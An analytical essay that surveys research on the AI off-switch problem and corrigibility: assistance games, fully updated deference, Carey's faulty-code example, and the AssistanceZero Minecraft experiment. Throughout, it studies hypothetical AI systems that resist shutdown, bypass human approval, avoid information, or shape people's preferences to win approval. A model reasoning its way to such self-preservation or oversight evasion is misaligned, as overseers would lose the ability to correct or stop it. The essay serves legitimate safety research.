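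The King Midas problem therefore remains in a different form. The robot can learn how much allergies matter compared with price, but only if the designer has included allergies among the things that might matter. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar finding by Carey, who showed that a robot with a wrong prior about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within an assistance game.

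### Neth's two reasons why a machine might not defer

Neth's example of the confident Rob drops the assumption that Rob is certain to learn what Alice really wants. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, perhaps even to herself. In the original theorem, Rob's prior affects only how much asking is worth, but when Alice's answers can mislead, it can also determine whether Rob asks.

Neth considers this a serious problem for Russell's proposal, which was attractive because engineers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. Specifying a good prior over those preferences may be just as hard. Ignoring Alice's rare mistakes will usually benefit her if Rob's confidence is justified, but when that confidence comes from a bad prior, the same reasoning leads Rob to ignore the person who could correct it. Neth applies this to a case from *Human Compatible*, in which a machine's plan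 would stop climate change but turn the sky orange for ever. A sufficiently confident machine might carry out the plan without asking.

The example also shows that listening is different from deferring. If Alice is wrong 2 percent of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob is willing to listen but would book even if she refused. A machine that consults people and pays attention to their answers has therefore not necessarily given them control.

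Neth's other reason is that a machine might avoid learning. The off-switch theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Neth drops each assumption in turn. Engineers might build a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and it may avoid information because the information could be misleading. A realistic machine also cannot be certain that it will update correctly, since exact updating takes too much computation in complicated problems. If it has any doubt about this, refusing free information maximizes its expected utility in some situations.

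These arguments show that deference can fail, but not how often it would. Neth replies that misleading answers are common in ordinary life, and that one failure could be catastrophic if a machine made an irreversible change. The point about misleading answers supports the conclusion more strongly, because it gives a reason to expect failures in practice. The argument about refusing information depends more on how engineers build the machine.

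### When the machine knows things people do not

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows the exact value of the robot's action, so she must understand its consequences as well as her own preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational. Russell co-wrote this paper too.

In their File Deletion Game, an AI writes code to delete some files from a person's computer. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, but the AI does not. The AI knows which version the code is for, but she does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

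| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She should approve if she has version 2.0 but refuse if she has version 1.0, because approving would then give her +3 or −5 with equal probability. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

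They do better if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. Code for version 1.0 then yields +3 or −1. When the AI asks, she knows that the code is for version 2.0, so she approves it only if she has version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, so even an AI that wants only what she wants has a reason to bypass her.

Giving the person more information can make the AI ask her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI asks about both kinds of code if she knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the whole number, she can safely approve one kind of code on version 1.1, but the other would do harm there. It is then best for the AI to ask only about the kind that is safe on 1.1 and run the other without asking. Garber and colleagues prove that letting the AI send a few more messages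 can also make it ask less often.

They prove more reassuring results for two extreme cases. The AI can always ask without losing anything if it has no useful information that the person lacks, and it never needs to ask if the person has no useful information that it lacks. A very capable assistant would probably fall between these extremes at first, because it would know more about consequences while its owner would know more about her own preferences. As it learned more about her preferences, it would move closer to the case in which it need not ask.

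Bypassing the person in the File Deletion Game raises the payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that it could still be harmful, because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, and people might want to keep control even when that lowers the payoff. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in real life.

### When asking has a cost or options are hard to compare

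The theorem also assumes that asking the person has no downside in itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops this assumption and the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to the other. Here, a person tells a robot which option she prefers in each of several pairs, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from her choices. It can then make a new recipe, keep the old one, or let her decide.

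If a person sometimes confuses recipes that she likes about equally, a robot that is certain of her tastes never defers to her. A robot must therefore be uncertain to defer to such a person, although uncertainty may not be enough. If answering is also a burden, a robot that is certain of her tastes never defers to her even if she is perfectly rational, because it would burden her and learn nothing. An uncertain robot defers only when the expected benefit exceeds the burden. The confident Rob in the hotel example would stop asking if the burden of each question on Alice exceeded 0.5, even if she never made a mistake.

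Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 imperfect choices. They compared four ways of estimating those tastes. Three kept track of uncertainty, and robots using them sometimes deferred. The fourth produced only a single best estimate, as Benavoli and colleagues say an ordinary neural network would. A robot using it never deferred, which in the model counts as disabling its off switch. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that engineers should not build AI with methods that ignore uncertainty. The simulations confirm what their theorem predicts, but they do not show that a real system built from neural networks would disable its off switch.

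In a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) drop the assumption that people can rank any two options. Someone choosing between a dull job near her family and an exciting one far away may have no overall preference between them without considering them equally good. If she has to choose repeatedly, she may pick different jobs on different days. A robot that assumes she can rank any two options will take this as a sign that she makes mistakes, which gives it less reason to defer to her.

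This problem may affect current AI, since developers often train language models by showing people two answers and making them pick one. Benavoli and colleagues want to let people say that they cannot compare the options. That would give the robot more accurate information, but it would not settle what the robot should do when neither option is better.

For shutdown itself, they propose a stricter rule that would give an instruction to shut down priority over everything else in the robot's objective, so no amount of success at a task could justify evading it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a similar scheme by Nayebi (2025), who proved that a machine could meet certain criteria for corrigibility without being uncertain about human preferences. Such a rule does not depend on the robot expecting to learn anything from the person who switches it off. But the rule is a fixed part of the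 objective, so the designers would have to specify correctly what counts as an instruction to shut down and what counts as evading one.

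## The dispute over whether that deference lasts

The off-switch theorem concerns a single decision, but a machine that worked for people for years would keep learning what they wanted. As it became less uncertain, it would have less reason to defer. Yudkowsky thinks a very capable machine would foresee this and resist shutdown from the start. Russell thinks this could happen only if the designers had given the machine a prior that ruled out what people really want.

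### What corrigibility asks of a machine

MIRI proposed in 2014 that researchers look for ways to make highly capable AI corrigible, according to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints parts of the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an early definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The creators decide what counts as a correction, so the system must cooperate even when it considers the change a mistake. It must neither stop people from pressing its shutdown button nor press the button itself, and any new AI it builds must also obey shutdown commands.

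Simple attempts to build such a machine fail. Suppose a button is meant to switch a machine's goal from following instructions to shutting down cleanly. While the machine has the first goal, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. A programmer might instead give it a single goal that scores it on following instructions until somebody presses the button and on shutting down cleanly afterwards. The machine would then prefer whichever score was easier to get, and if that was the score for shutting down, it might frighten people into pressing the button. The programmer could scale the scores so that the machine expects the same from each, but this works only until its circumstances change. If a setback lowers the score it expects from following instructions, it again has a reason to get the button pressed.

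Making a machine uncertain about its objective seemed to offer a way around these difficulties, since a machine that knew its objective might be wrong could want the correction too.

### The option of learning first

Yudkowsky considers this hope in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. He imagines an AI that thinks one of three utility functions is the true one and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI believes that people know which function is right, or at least act as if they do. It starts to pursue the first function, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first function is wrong and gives each of the other two a probability of one half.

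The AI seems to have five options. It could carry on with the first function, switch to the second, switch to the third, aim for a compromise between the second and third, or let the programmers shut it down and pursue their own aims. Shutdown is the best option if people working alone would, on average, score higher on the true function than the compromise would. This can be true even if people are much less capable than the AI, because they know what to aim for.

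This doesn't always favour shutdown. If the two remaining functions count paperclips and staples, a universe made half of each would probably score higher than anything people would do. But a realistic AI would have to consider far more than two functions, and a compromise among thousands would score badly on each.

Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option. The AI could avoid being shut down, learn as much as it can about which function is right, and only then optimize.

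Suppose a machine manages all the land in a valley and has two hypotheses left about what people want there: as much farmland as possible or as much forest as possible. If it divides the land equally, it expects to score 0.5 out of 1. If people switch it off and manage the land themselves, it expects 0.6, because they know what they want but work less efficiently. If it avoids shutdown and finds out which they want before dividing the land, it expects 0.95, losing 0.05 to the delay. Now suppose people actually want to keep living in the valley, and either plan would leave no room for their houses.

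| What the machine does | Value it expects | Value to people if one hypothesis is true | Value to people if neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the land | 0.5 | 0.5 | possibly 0 |
| Lets people switch it off | 0.6 | 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns, then acts | 0.95 | 0.95 | possibly 0 |

The machine chooses by comparing expected values, which are the same whether or not one of its two hypotheses is true, so it resists shutdown in both cases. If one is true, people end up better off than they would have been alone, but if both are false, people cannot stop the machine and may lose everything.

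The result depends on how capable the machine is. A weaker machine that expected only 0.55 from learning first would let people switch it off. The result also depends on the machine never suspecting that both hypotheses are wrong. If it expected that in that case learning first would achieve nothing and shutdown would still be worth 0.6, it would accept shutdown once it put the chance of both being wrong above about 37 percent.

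People running towards the off switch could raise this suspicion if none of the machine's hypotheses predicted it, since a competent reasoner would then have a reason to look for new ones. But a machine whose model of people includes frequent panic would have predicted the rush and would learn little from it. Arbital makes the more general objection that a machine normally takes new evidence into account and then trusts its revised judgment. To accept shutdown, it would have to believe that its judgment would still be worse than people's after it had considered everything, including their attempt to stop it.

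Yudkowsky considers making the AI believe that it can never find out which utility function is right, so that it has nothing to gain by staying on. But the AI defers only because it thinks people's behaviour depends on the true function, and if their behaviour does depend on it, the AI can learn the function by watching them.

The problem also arises before the machine has finished learning. If it can predict that it will eventually want to run the valley without interference, it already has a reason to protect itself. This is why Yudkowsky is not reassured by the possibility that full updating is far off.

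*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds a milder version of the problem in an off-switch game that lasts 100 rounds. A robot proposes an action, and the person tells it to shut down. If the game had only one round, the robot would have no reason to refuse. With 99 rounds left, it does better to skip its turn and propose something else, so it stays on. The robot becomes obedient again if the person can answer "wait" as well as "shut down", because she can then reject one action without rejecting all later ones. If she still says "shut down", the robot can infer that it has nothing better to offer. The disobedient robots in the essay tend to pause or gather information, and are unlikely to carry out the rejected action. That is less alarming than Yudkowsky's scenario, but these robots have a correct model of the person, unlike the machine in the valley.

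### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

The blogger Scott Alexander explained fully updated deference in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and published replies from both men. In his version, programmers try to build an AI that pursues human preferences, but it learns to care only about people's favourite colour. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips of that colour, which it guesses is blue. The programmers try to switch it off and point out that it may have the colour wrong. It asks them their favourite colour, and when they say red, it kills everybody and makes red paperclips.

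Russell objected that an AI could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except a few kinds of paperclip. He would give the AI a weak prior, which rules out very little, and let evidence narrow it gradually. As long as the AI could still learn more, it would generally act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI does not have to be certain before it stops deferring. It stops gathering evidence once it expects the drawbacks of gathering more to outweigh the benefits, and then acts on the average of the possibilities that remain. He thinks that for any learning rule people now know how to state, this average would be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

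Russell also considered a prior that excludes the true objective but includes one that is 0.1 percent different. He wrote that if people received 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. This is true, but it measures the difference by how much value people lose. An objective can also differ by 0.1 percent in its description, and if Yudkowsky is right that human values are complex and fragile, a tiny omission from the description could eliminate nearly all of that value. Russell's reply works only if objectives with similar descriptions usually lead to outcomes of similar value.

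Russell's most interesting reply is that the sixth option, continuing to observe people, is an action like any other, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. An AI that isn't sure whether people would allow it to go on observing, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, should announce its plan and let them decide. Russell saw nothing to worry about if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

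The valley example shows where this reply fails. Suppose the machine asks people whether it may stay on, learn what they want and then act. It expects this plan to achieve 0.95 under both of its hypotheses, so it already believes that anyone thinking clearly would say yes. If it also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they will refuse by mistake, asking is worth 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.915, which is less than the 0.95 it expects from going ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved the corresponding result that a robot certain of an action's value waits for a person's decision only if it considers her perfectly rational.

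The machine in the valley is very uncertain about what people want but has no doubt that its plan is good for them. Russell's theorem requires doubt about the plan, which a broad prior would usually supply because it would include hypotheses under which staying on against people's wishes is harmful. The reply therefore succeeds if the prior is as broad as Russell intends, but a prior that omits those hypotheses gives no protection.

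Alexander thought Russell and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Russell's argument makes sense if it could not, and Yudkowsky's if it could. This seems right but incomplete. Yudkowsky also argued that an AI whose learning rule reliably arrived at human values would be safe because it wanted the right things, but still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule. On his view, objective uncertainty does not make an AI accept correction, though it might one day produce an AI that doesn't need it.

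### Carey's faulty machine

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already examined the effect of programmers' mistakes in assistance games, which were originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and gives advice, but the machine decides. A machine programmed without errors would follow her advice.

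There is also a 10 percent chance that the machine's code contains a wrong sign. The faulty machine assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says and however much it learns about which case it is in. The action is disastrous in half of these cases, or 5 percent of the time overall. These disasters lower the person's average result by 2.5, more than the machine's good work can make up for. Even with perfect advice, the game is worth about −1 to the person.

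An off switch does not help if the machine can choose to ignore it, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty machine always estimates that continuing is worth at least 2. Carey then considers a machine that has to shut down when told to. The person can now recommend the safe action and press the switch if the machine is about to take the risky one. This is worth 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the code is correct and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

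The improvement disappears if the machine can find a route that avoids the switch, since the faulty machine will take it. Programmers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then a machine with correct code would also shut itself down and do no work. They could instead set the shutdown reward equal to what the machine would have received by carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the machine's reward, and fails if it slightly increases it, for example because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else.

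These games prove that uncertainty about one number in an objective cannot make up for an error in the formula that contains it. Carey points out that the earlier theorems do not apply here because they assume the machine's beliefs about the person's objective are correct. The games do not show how common such errors would be. Carey chose the 10 percent error rate and the loss of 50, and the faulty machine never considers that its own code might be wrong.

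A prediction test might miss this kind of error. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey a person for a while, check how well its model predicts her orders, and keep obeying her if the model does badly. Suppose a robot cannot tell ordinary coffee from decaffeinated. Its owner always makes decaffeinated coffee, and the robot predicts every time that she will make coffee. It passes the test with a perfect score, then starts making her ordinary coffee. Carey gives an abstract version of this example and adds that if the better action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown instructions permanently.

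Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module with code that engineers can check rigorously, rather than on every part of the machine being correct. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. Although MIRI supported the research, Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a machine within Russell's framework.

Later work has mostly looked for ways to make AI corrigible that don't rely on uncertainty about its objective. Nayebi proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) that no machine that maximizes a single stream of reward can meet all five of MIRI's criteria for corrigibility in every environment where it can tamper with its rewards or shut down. Nayebi's scheme therefore ranks separate safety rewards above the task reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible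 version, using the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without losing reward.

Developers might also train an AI to defer without relying on a theorem. *The Veto Variable* describes researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance during training could make corrigibility stable. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* predicts instead that training will produce habits that only resemble corrigibility and that fail as the AI becomes more capable. It adds that solving hard problems requires finding ways around obstacles, which can include people's attempts to correct the AI. These claims concern goal misgeneralization, so experiments on trained systems could provide more direct evidence about them than either side's theorems do.

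### Is this only the problem of a wrong prior?

Defenders of objective uncertainty have argued that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI considers three utility functions, none of which is the true one. If the true function were among them, the AI would refuse to shut down because it expected to do better by people's own standards, and it would usually be right. When it was wrong, it would have a false belief, which might come from a bad prior or a programming error. The defenders say researchers should work on those problems directly. A prior over every possible computer program would include everything a program can express, although no computer could do the exact calculations.

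This rebuttal's conclusion follows if the prior is good enough. In the valley, a machine with the truth among its hypotheses gives people 0.95, and switching it off would leave them 0.35 worse off. Even then, deference might have some use if people know a fact the machine lacks, as in the File Deletion Game.

The rebuttal does not show that uncertainty about the objective protects against designers' mistakes, because the prior may be one of those mistakes. If a machine accepts correction only when its prior is good, people can't correct it when the prior is bad, which is when they most need to. A comment below *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes a similar distinction. An assistance game gives people one level of corrigibility, since they can correct the machine's beliefs about its objective. Ideally, they could also correct how it forms those beliefs, how it would respond to that correction,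 and so on.

The valley machine shows the difference between these levels. It would accept evidence that people prefer forest to farmland, because that helps it choose between its two hypotheses. But it would resist a programmer who tried to add houses as a third hypothesis, because a machine that made room for houses would, by its present standards, be wasting land.

### A robot that learns in one step

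*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) proved that a robot can still be open to correction when it starts out strongly believing that a person wants something other than what she does. In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks and each have one block left. The shape may need both blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. The person knows which shape she wants and goes first.

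An ordinary learning robot assumes that she acts as if she were working alone. If she wants both blocks at the side, she has to put hers there. If she wants the other shape, she is equally likely to start with either position. When the robot sees her put a block at the side, the probability it gives to the first shape rises from b to

2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.2, it rises only to one third. The robot still thinks the other shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. Either way it builds the wrong shape, and nothing she does can prevent this if b is below one third, because one move cannot give the robot enough evidence, however rational it believes her to be.

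Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that she chooses her move partly to inform it. If she wanted one block on top, she would place it there herself, since that would leave no doubt. So when she places a block at the side, the robot infers that she wants both at the side. If she is perfectly rational, this one move makes the robot certain of her goal, as long as it started with any nonzero probability for that goal.

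The theorem covers games in which every possible goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person. It also assumes that she is perfectly rational and that her real goal is one of those the robot considers. If she wanted both blocks on top, she would put hers there, and the robot would take this as a request for one on top and one at the side.

The result supports Russell on one point, since it shows that how a robot interprets people can matter more than how confident it is at the start. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because "corrigible" here means only that a person can communicate any goal on the robot's list, not that she can change the list or switch the robot off. Such fast learning could even make fully updated deference arrive sooner. A robot that is certain of someone's goal after one move has no reason to treat her later objections as evidence about that goal,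 even if her first move was a mistake.

Neth sees a general dilemma in results of this kind. Strong assumptions make it possible to prove that a machine will defer, but real machines may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions apply to more machines, but much less follows from them.

### From possible minds to possible priors

Yudkowsky's argument in this dispute resembles his earlier argument that few possible minds care about people in the right way. Here he argues that few of the priors and learning rules people might give a machine would lead it to what people want. Russell replies that engineers can deliberately choose a prior that rules out very little, much as critics in the earlier debate pointed out that engineers do not pick designs at random.

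Russell holds that a rule for learning human preferences is simpler than the preferences themselves. He compares the task to finding the square root of a number with a trillion digits. Nobody could guess the answer, but a programmer can write a short procedure that finds it and prove that the procedure is correct. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences, but he denies that anyone knows such a rule.

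The parallel is weakest for priors, because evidence can correct them. Suppose a machine starts out 99 percent sure that people want farmland when they really want forest, and that each thing it observes is twice as likely if they want forest. After 20 independent observations, it will be more than 99.9 percent sure that they want forest. A machine that started with the opposite belief would reach the same conclusion sooner. Machines with different priors can therefore reach the same answer, as long as none of the priors rules it out. Minds with different final goals do not converge in this way, since a mind that only wants to count grains of sand will not come to care about people by learning more about them.

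The parallel is much closer for learning rules. Suppose a man buys cigarettes every day. He may want to smoke, or he may be trying to stop and failing. If both explanations predict his purchases equally well, a machine that starts out rating the first as nine times as likely as the second will still do so after a thousand purchases. The man could tell the machine that he wants to stop, but its learning rule determines how much weight his words get relative to his actions. Alexander wrote and rewrote his article while frowning and occasionally cursing the keyboard, and he asked whether this meant he preferred to spend his time that way.

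Machines with different rules for interpreting behaviour could watch the same people for ever and still infer different objectives. A broad prior does not prevent this, because the observations fit more than one objective. Designers have to decide what counts as a mistake, whose considered judgment matters, and when a change of mind is an improvement. If they decide badly, the machine will treat people's complaints as more data to interpret by the same bad rule.

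Counting possible rules gives no probability of disaster, for the same reason that counting possible minds did not. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that the rules researchers can write down are bad. His evidence is that the attempts so far have failed. According to Arbital, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal made by 2017, and in 2022 Yudkowsky told Russell that he could show how any clearly stated rule would kill people. This record is a good reason to doubt the next proposal, but a weaker reason to think that no proposal will work, especially since few people have tried. In the 2022 exchange, Russell did not offer a rule that he could show would arrive at human values.

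If such a rule fails, Russell's and Yudkowsky's explanations of indifference describe the same machine, one that has stopped learning and now has a fixed objective that leaves out something people care about. Russell told Alexander that the paperclip example only repeated the basic point that an AI with a fixed, "known" objective will not want to be switched off. He meant this as a criticism, but Yudkowsky could accept the description. They disagree about how likely engineers are to build such a machine while trying to follow Russell's principles.

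Their disagreement assumes that engineers can choose the prior and the rule. Alexander had written that nobody knows how to make a modern AI uncertain about its objective. Russell replied that this is true only of AI based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program. Yudkowsky answered that researchers can train a system to make a webcam show a certain image, but do not know how to direct it at the actual paperclips in front of the webcam. If he is right, developers will have to train a machine to be uncertain, and goal misgeneralization will then apply to the prior it learns too.

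## How hard the problem is on each account

Russell and Yudkowsky could agree about why AI might be indifferent to people and still disagree about whether anyone can prevent it. Calling the problem fixable can mean that someone can describe a safe design, that developers can build it with current methods, or that everyone who builds powerful AI will use it. Similarly, an architect may know how to design a fireproof theatre before anyone can make the fire doors it needs, and once someone can, some owners will leave them out to save money.

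| | Russell | Yudkowsky | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone state a safe design? | Yes in outline, with many open problems | Not yet | Perhaps, by having the machine learn values |
| Can developers build it with current methods? | Not with language models trained on text | No | He leaves this open |
| Will everyone adopt it? | Agreement is possible, enforcement doubtful | He wants development to stop first | Competition makes it less likely |

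### Where the three authors stand

Russell is most hopeful about stating a design. His 2022 essay lists encouraging results about assistance games besides the off-switch theorem. Under certain assumptions about the robot's prior, people are on average no worse off with the robot than without it. A robot that doesn't know how much people value something will generally leave it alone, so it would step around a pile of papers on the floor instead of tidying them away. Even a robot that knows nothing about people's preferences will act to give them more options.

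Stuart Russell is much less hopeful about the systems that companies now build. In New Delhi in February 2026, he objected to making AI more capable first and trying to add safety afterwards, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). His own programme means rebuilding most branches of AI, which takes time. In 2022 he thought there was enough time, because he expected general-purpose AI to need several conceptual breakthroughs. MIRI is uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Some of the disagreement about how hard the problem is therefore comes from different estimates of how much time is left to solve it.

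Yudkowsky thinks nobody yet knows the learning rule that a safe design would need, as he told Russell in 2022. He also doubts that developers could train a modern AI to follow such a rule if they had it, though he does not think a safe design is impossible.

Some people who work on these systems share the second doubt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

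Bostrom calls the task of giving a machine acceptable final goals the value-loading problem. In *Superintelligence* he saw little promise in writing out human values in code, and little in reinforcement learning, because a clever enough system might seize control of its own reward. He thought having the machine learn what people value was potentially promising, but that nobody yet knew how to define what it should learn. He also worried that developers racing each other would neglect safety.

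In a 2026 working paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He varies the initial level of risk and the rate of progress in safety in his calculations. He treats the difficulty as an unknown, whereas Yudkowsky thinks there is already enough evidence to expect failure.

### The obstacles Russell admits

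A machine that learns what people want from what they do has to allow for the fact that people sometimes act against their own preferences. Russell gives the example of someone who loses a chess game by making a bad move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. To avoid this, it needs a realistic model of how people think.

People also divide large tasks into smaller ones, and a single action makes sense only as part of the larger task. Someone writing an essay decides to write the introduction, then a sentence, then a word, rather than considering every possible sequence of words. A machine that saw her delete a page would have to determine whether she was giving up on the essay or improving it.

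A second obstacle is that preferences change. Russell asks whether a machine built in 2022 should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average of the two. He also warns that the machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

Suppose a reading assistant picks books its owner enjoys six times in ten while she likes difficult novels, but would succeed nine times in ten if she preferred thrillers. If its designers score it by her tastes at the time she reads, it can raise its score by changing them. If they score it by the tastes she has today, it has an incentive to keep her from ever developing new ones, and it would be wrong to treat a child that way. Designers can't avoid the choice by forbidding all influence, since Russell thinks people acquire many of their preferences from those around them.

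People's preferences also conflict. Suppose a robot serves two neighbours, and an hour of loud music would be worth 3 to Ben and −5 to Cara. The total is −2, so the robot keeps the music off. But a utility function records only how one person ranks options and gambles, so doubling every number in Ben's describes his preferences equally well. The music is then worth 6 to him, the total is 1, and the robot turns it on. The robot can't learn which scale to use from any choice Ben makes about his own life. Russell also asks what to do about people who want others to suffer, and about goods that people value because they have more of them than their neighbours.

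None of these problems has to be solved perfectly for a machine to be safe. A robot that strikes a poor compromise over music annoys people, but they can complain. Manipulation is a more serious threat. A robot that can change what a person wants can make sure she will approve before it asks her, which undermines the off-switch theorem.

### Whether people have a utility function at all

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that a machine unsure of a person's utility function still assumes the person has one. A utility function ranks one of any two outcomes above the other or treats them as tied. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he was right, some choices between them have no correct ranking for a machine to discover, however long it observes the person.

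Spizzirri also points out that, as with the man who buys cigarettes every day, the same choice can have several explanations, including a deep commitment, a whim or an attempt to influence what the machine does later. Assistance games deal with this by assuming a form for human values and using behaviour to fill in the details, but behaviour cannot show that the assumed form is right.

Designers could let the machine treat some options as incomparable, as Benavoli and colleagues suggest. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement but thinks it only postpones the difficulty. To act, the machine still has to weigh the values somehow, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, and nobody can answer every question a busy machine might ask.

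The objection is strongest against a machine meant to run the world on people's behalf. For smaller tasks, a utility function may be a harmless simplification. Berlin's view is also contested, though Spizzirri treats it as refuting the assumption. And a person who cannot rank two careers can still tell a machine not to choose for her, so a design that leaves such decisions to people may depend less on the theory than Spizzirri supposes.

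Spizzirri objects to a specification of values only when it stops changing in response to what it governs. Suppose developers train an assistant to get people's consent before it acts, and it becomes so close to its users that they agree to things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets consent in the original sense, but consent in that sense no longer captures what the developers cared about. Russell's machine would update its beliefs about what people prefer, but not the assumptions it uses to interpret those preferences. Spizzirri instead proposes an AI that develops its values through continuing social experience, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can be achieved.

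### An assistance game in Minecraft

For years, assistance games were too small to show much about whether developers could build Russell's design. *AssistanceZero*, which Russell co-wrote, describes a much larger one. A person and an AI assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Each position holds one of ten types of block, counting air. Only the person sees the finished house, which appears as a transparent blueprint. The two share a score, which goes up by one when either correctly places or removes a block and down by one when either makes a mistake.

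The houses came from a collection people built for an earlier study, and the researchers set some aside for testing. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many for a program to consider one at a time.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. It didn't know what the house should look like, so most of its early blocks were wrong and lost points. The researchers then rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a training signal for choosing the right ones. These changes raised the share of the house it built to about 7 percent. A footnote warns that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, because it might gain by stopping the person from working. This is an example of the King Midas problem, which the research was trying to solve.

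The method that worked separates inferring the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to suggest actions, estimate the future score, predict the person's next move, and give a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house. A search program then simulates many sequences of moves and uses the network's predictions to score them. AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, uses a similar search, but its definition of winning is given in advance.

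Training also required a simulated person. Simulated builders that pursued the goal almost perfectly were bad at predicting what real people did and produced the worst assistants, so Russell's warning about irrational behaviour evidently matters even in a block-building task. The researchers got better results by combining planning with imitation of five real people recorded in 18 building sessions.

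The researchers compared this assistant with two others trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict a builder's moves. The other started with the same training, then learned to imitate an expert human helper. All three worked with the same simulated person.

| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
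| Trained to predict a builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Further trained to imitate a helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of an AI's answers become its reward. The researchers hope to replace this method in language models, but they left it out because people would have had to judge each of the assistant's actions, and more than half of those only move it around the grid.

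Sixteen volunteers then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7 on average, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Volunteers were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, this assistant removed the others like them.

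Here a neural network represents uncertainty about a vast number of goals, as part of a program that people wrote. This is useful evidence for Russell, who told Alexander to expect roughly this combination.

The assistant is still far from a frontier language model. The researchers knew the right answer for every training house and could calculate the score exactly, which nobody can do for human values. The assistant can give some probability to any arrangement of blocks, so it doesn't rule out any house, unlike the machine in the valley, whose hypotheses left houses out. It can also only move, place blocks and break them, and the experiment did not test whether it would accept being switched off.

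The researchers leave language models to future work. They suggest using one language model to play a person with a task and another to judge whether the assistant has completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still lose points with the judge. But that verdict would itself be an objective, and a capable assistant might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

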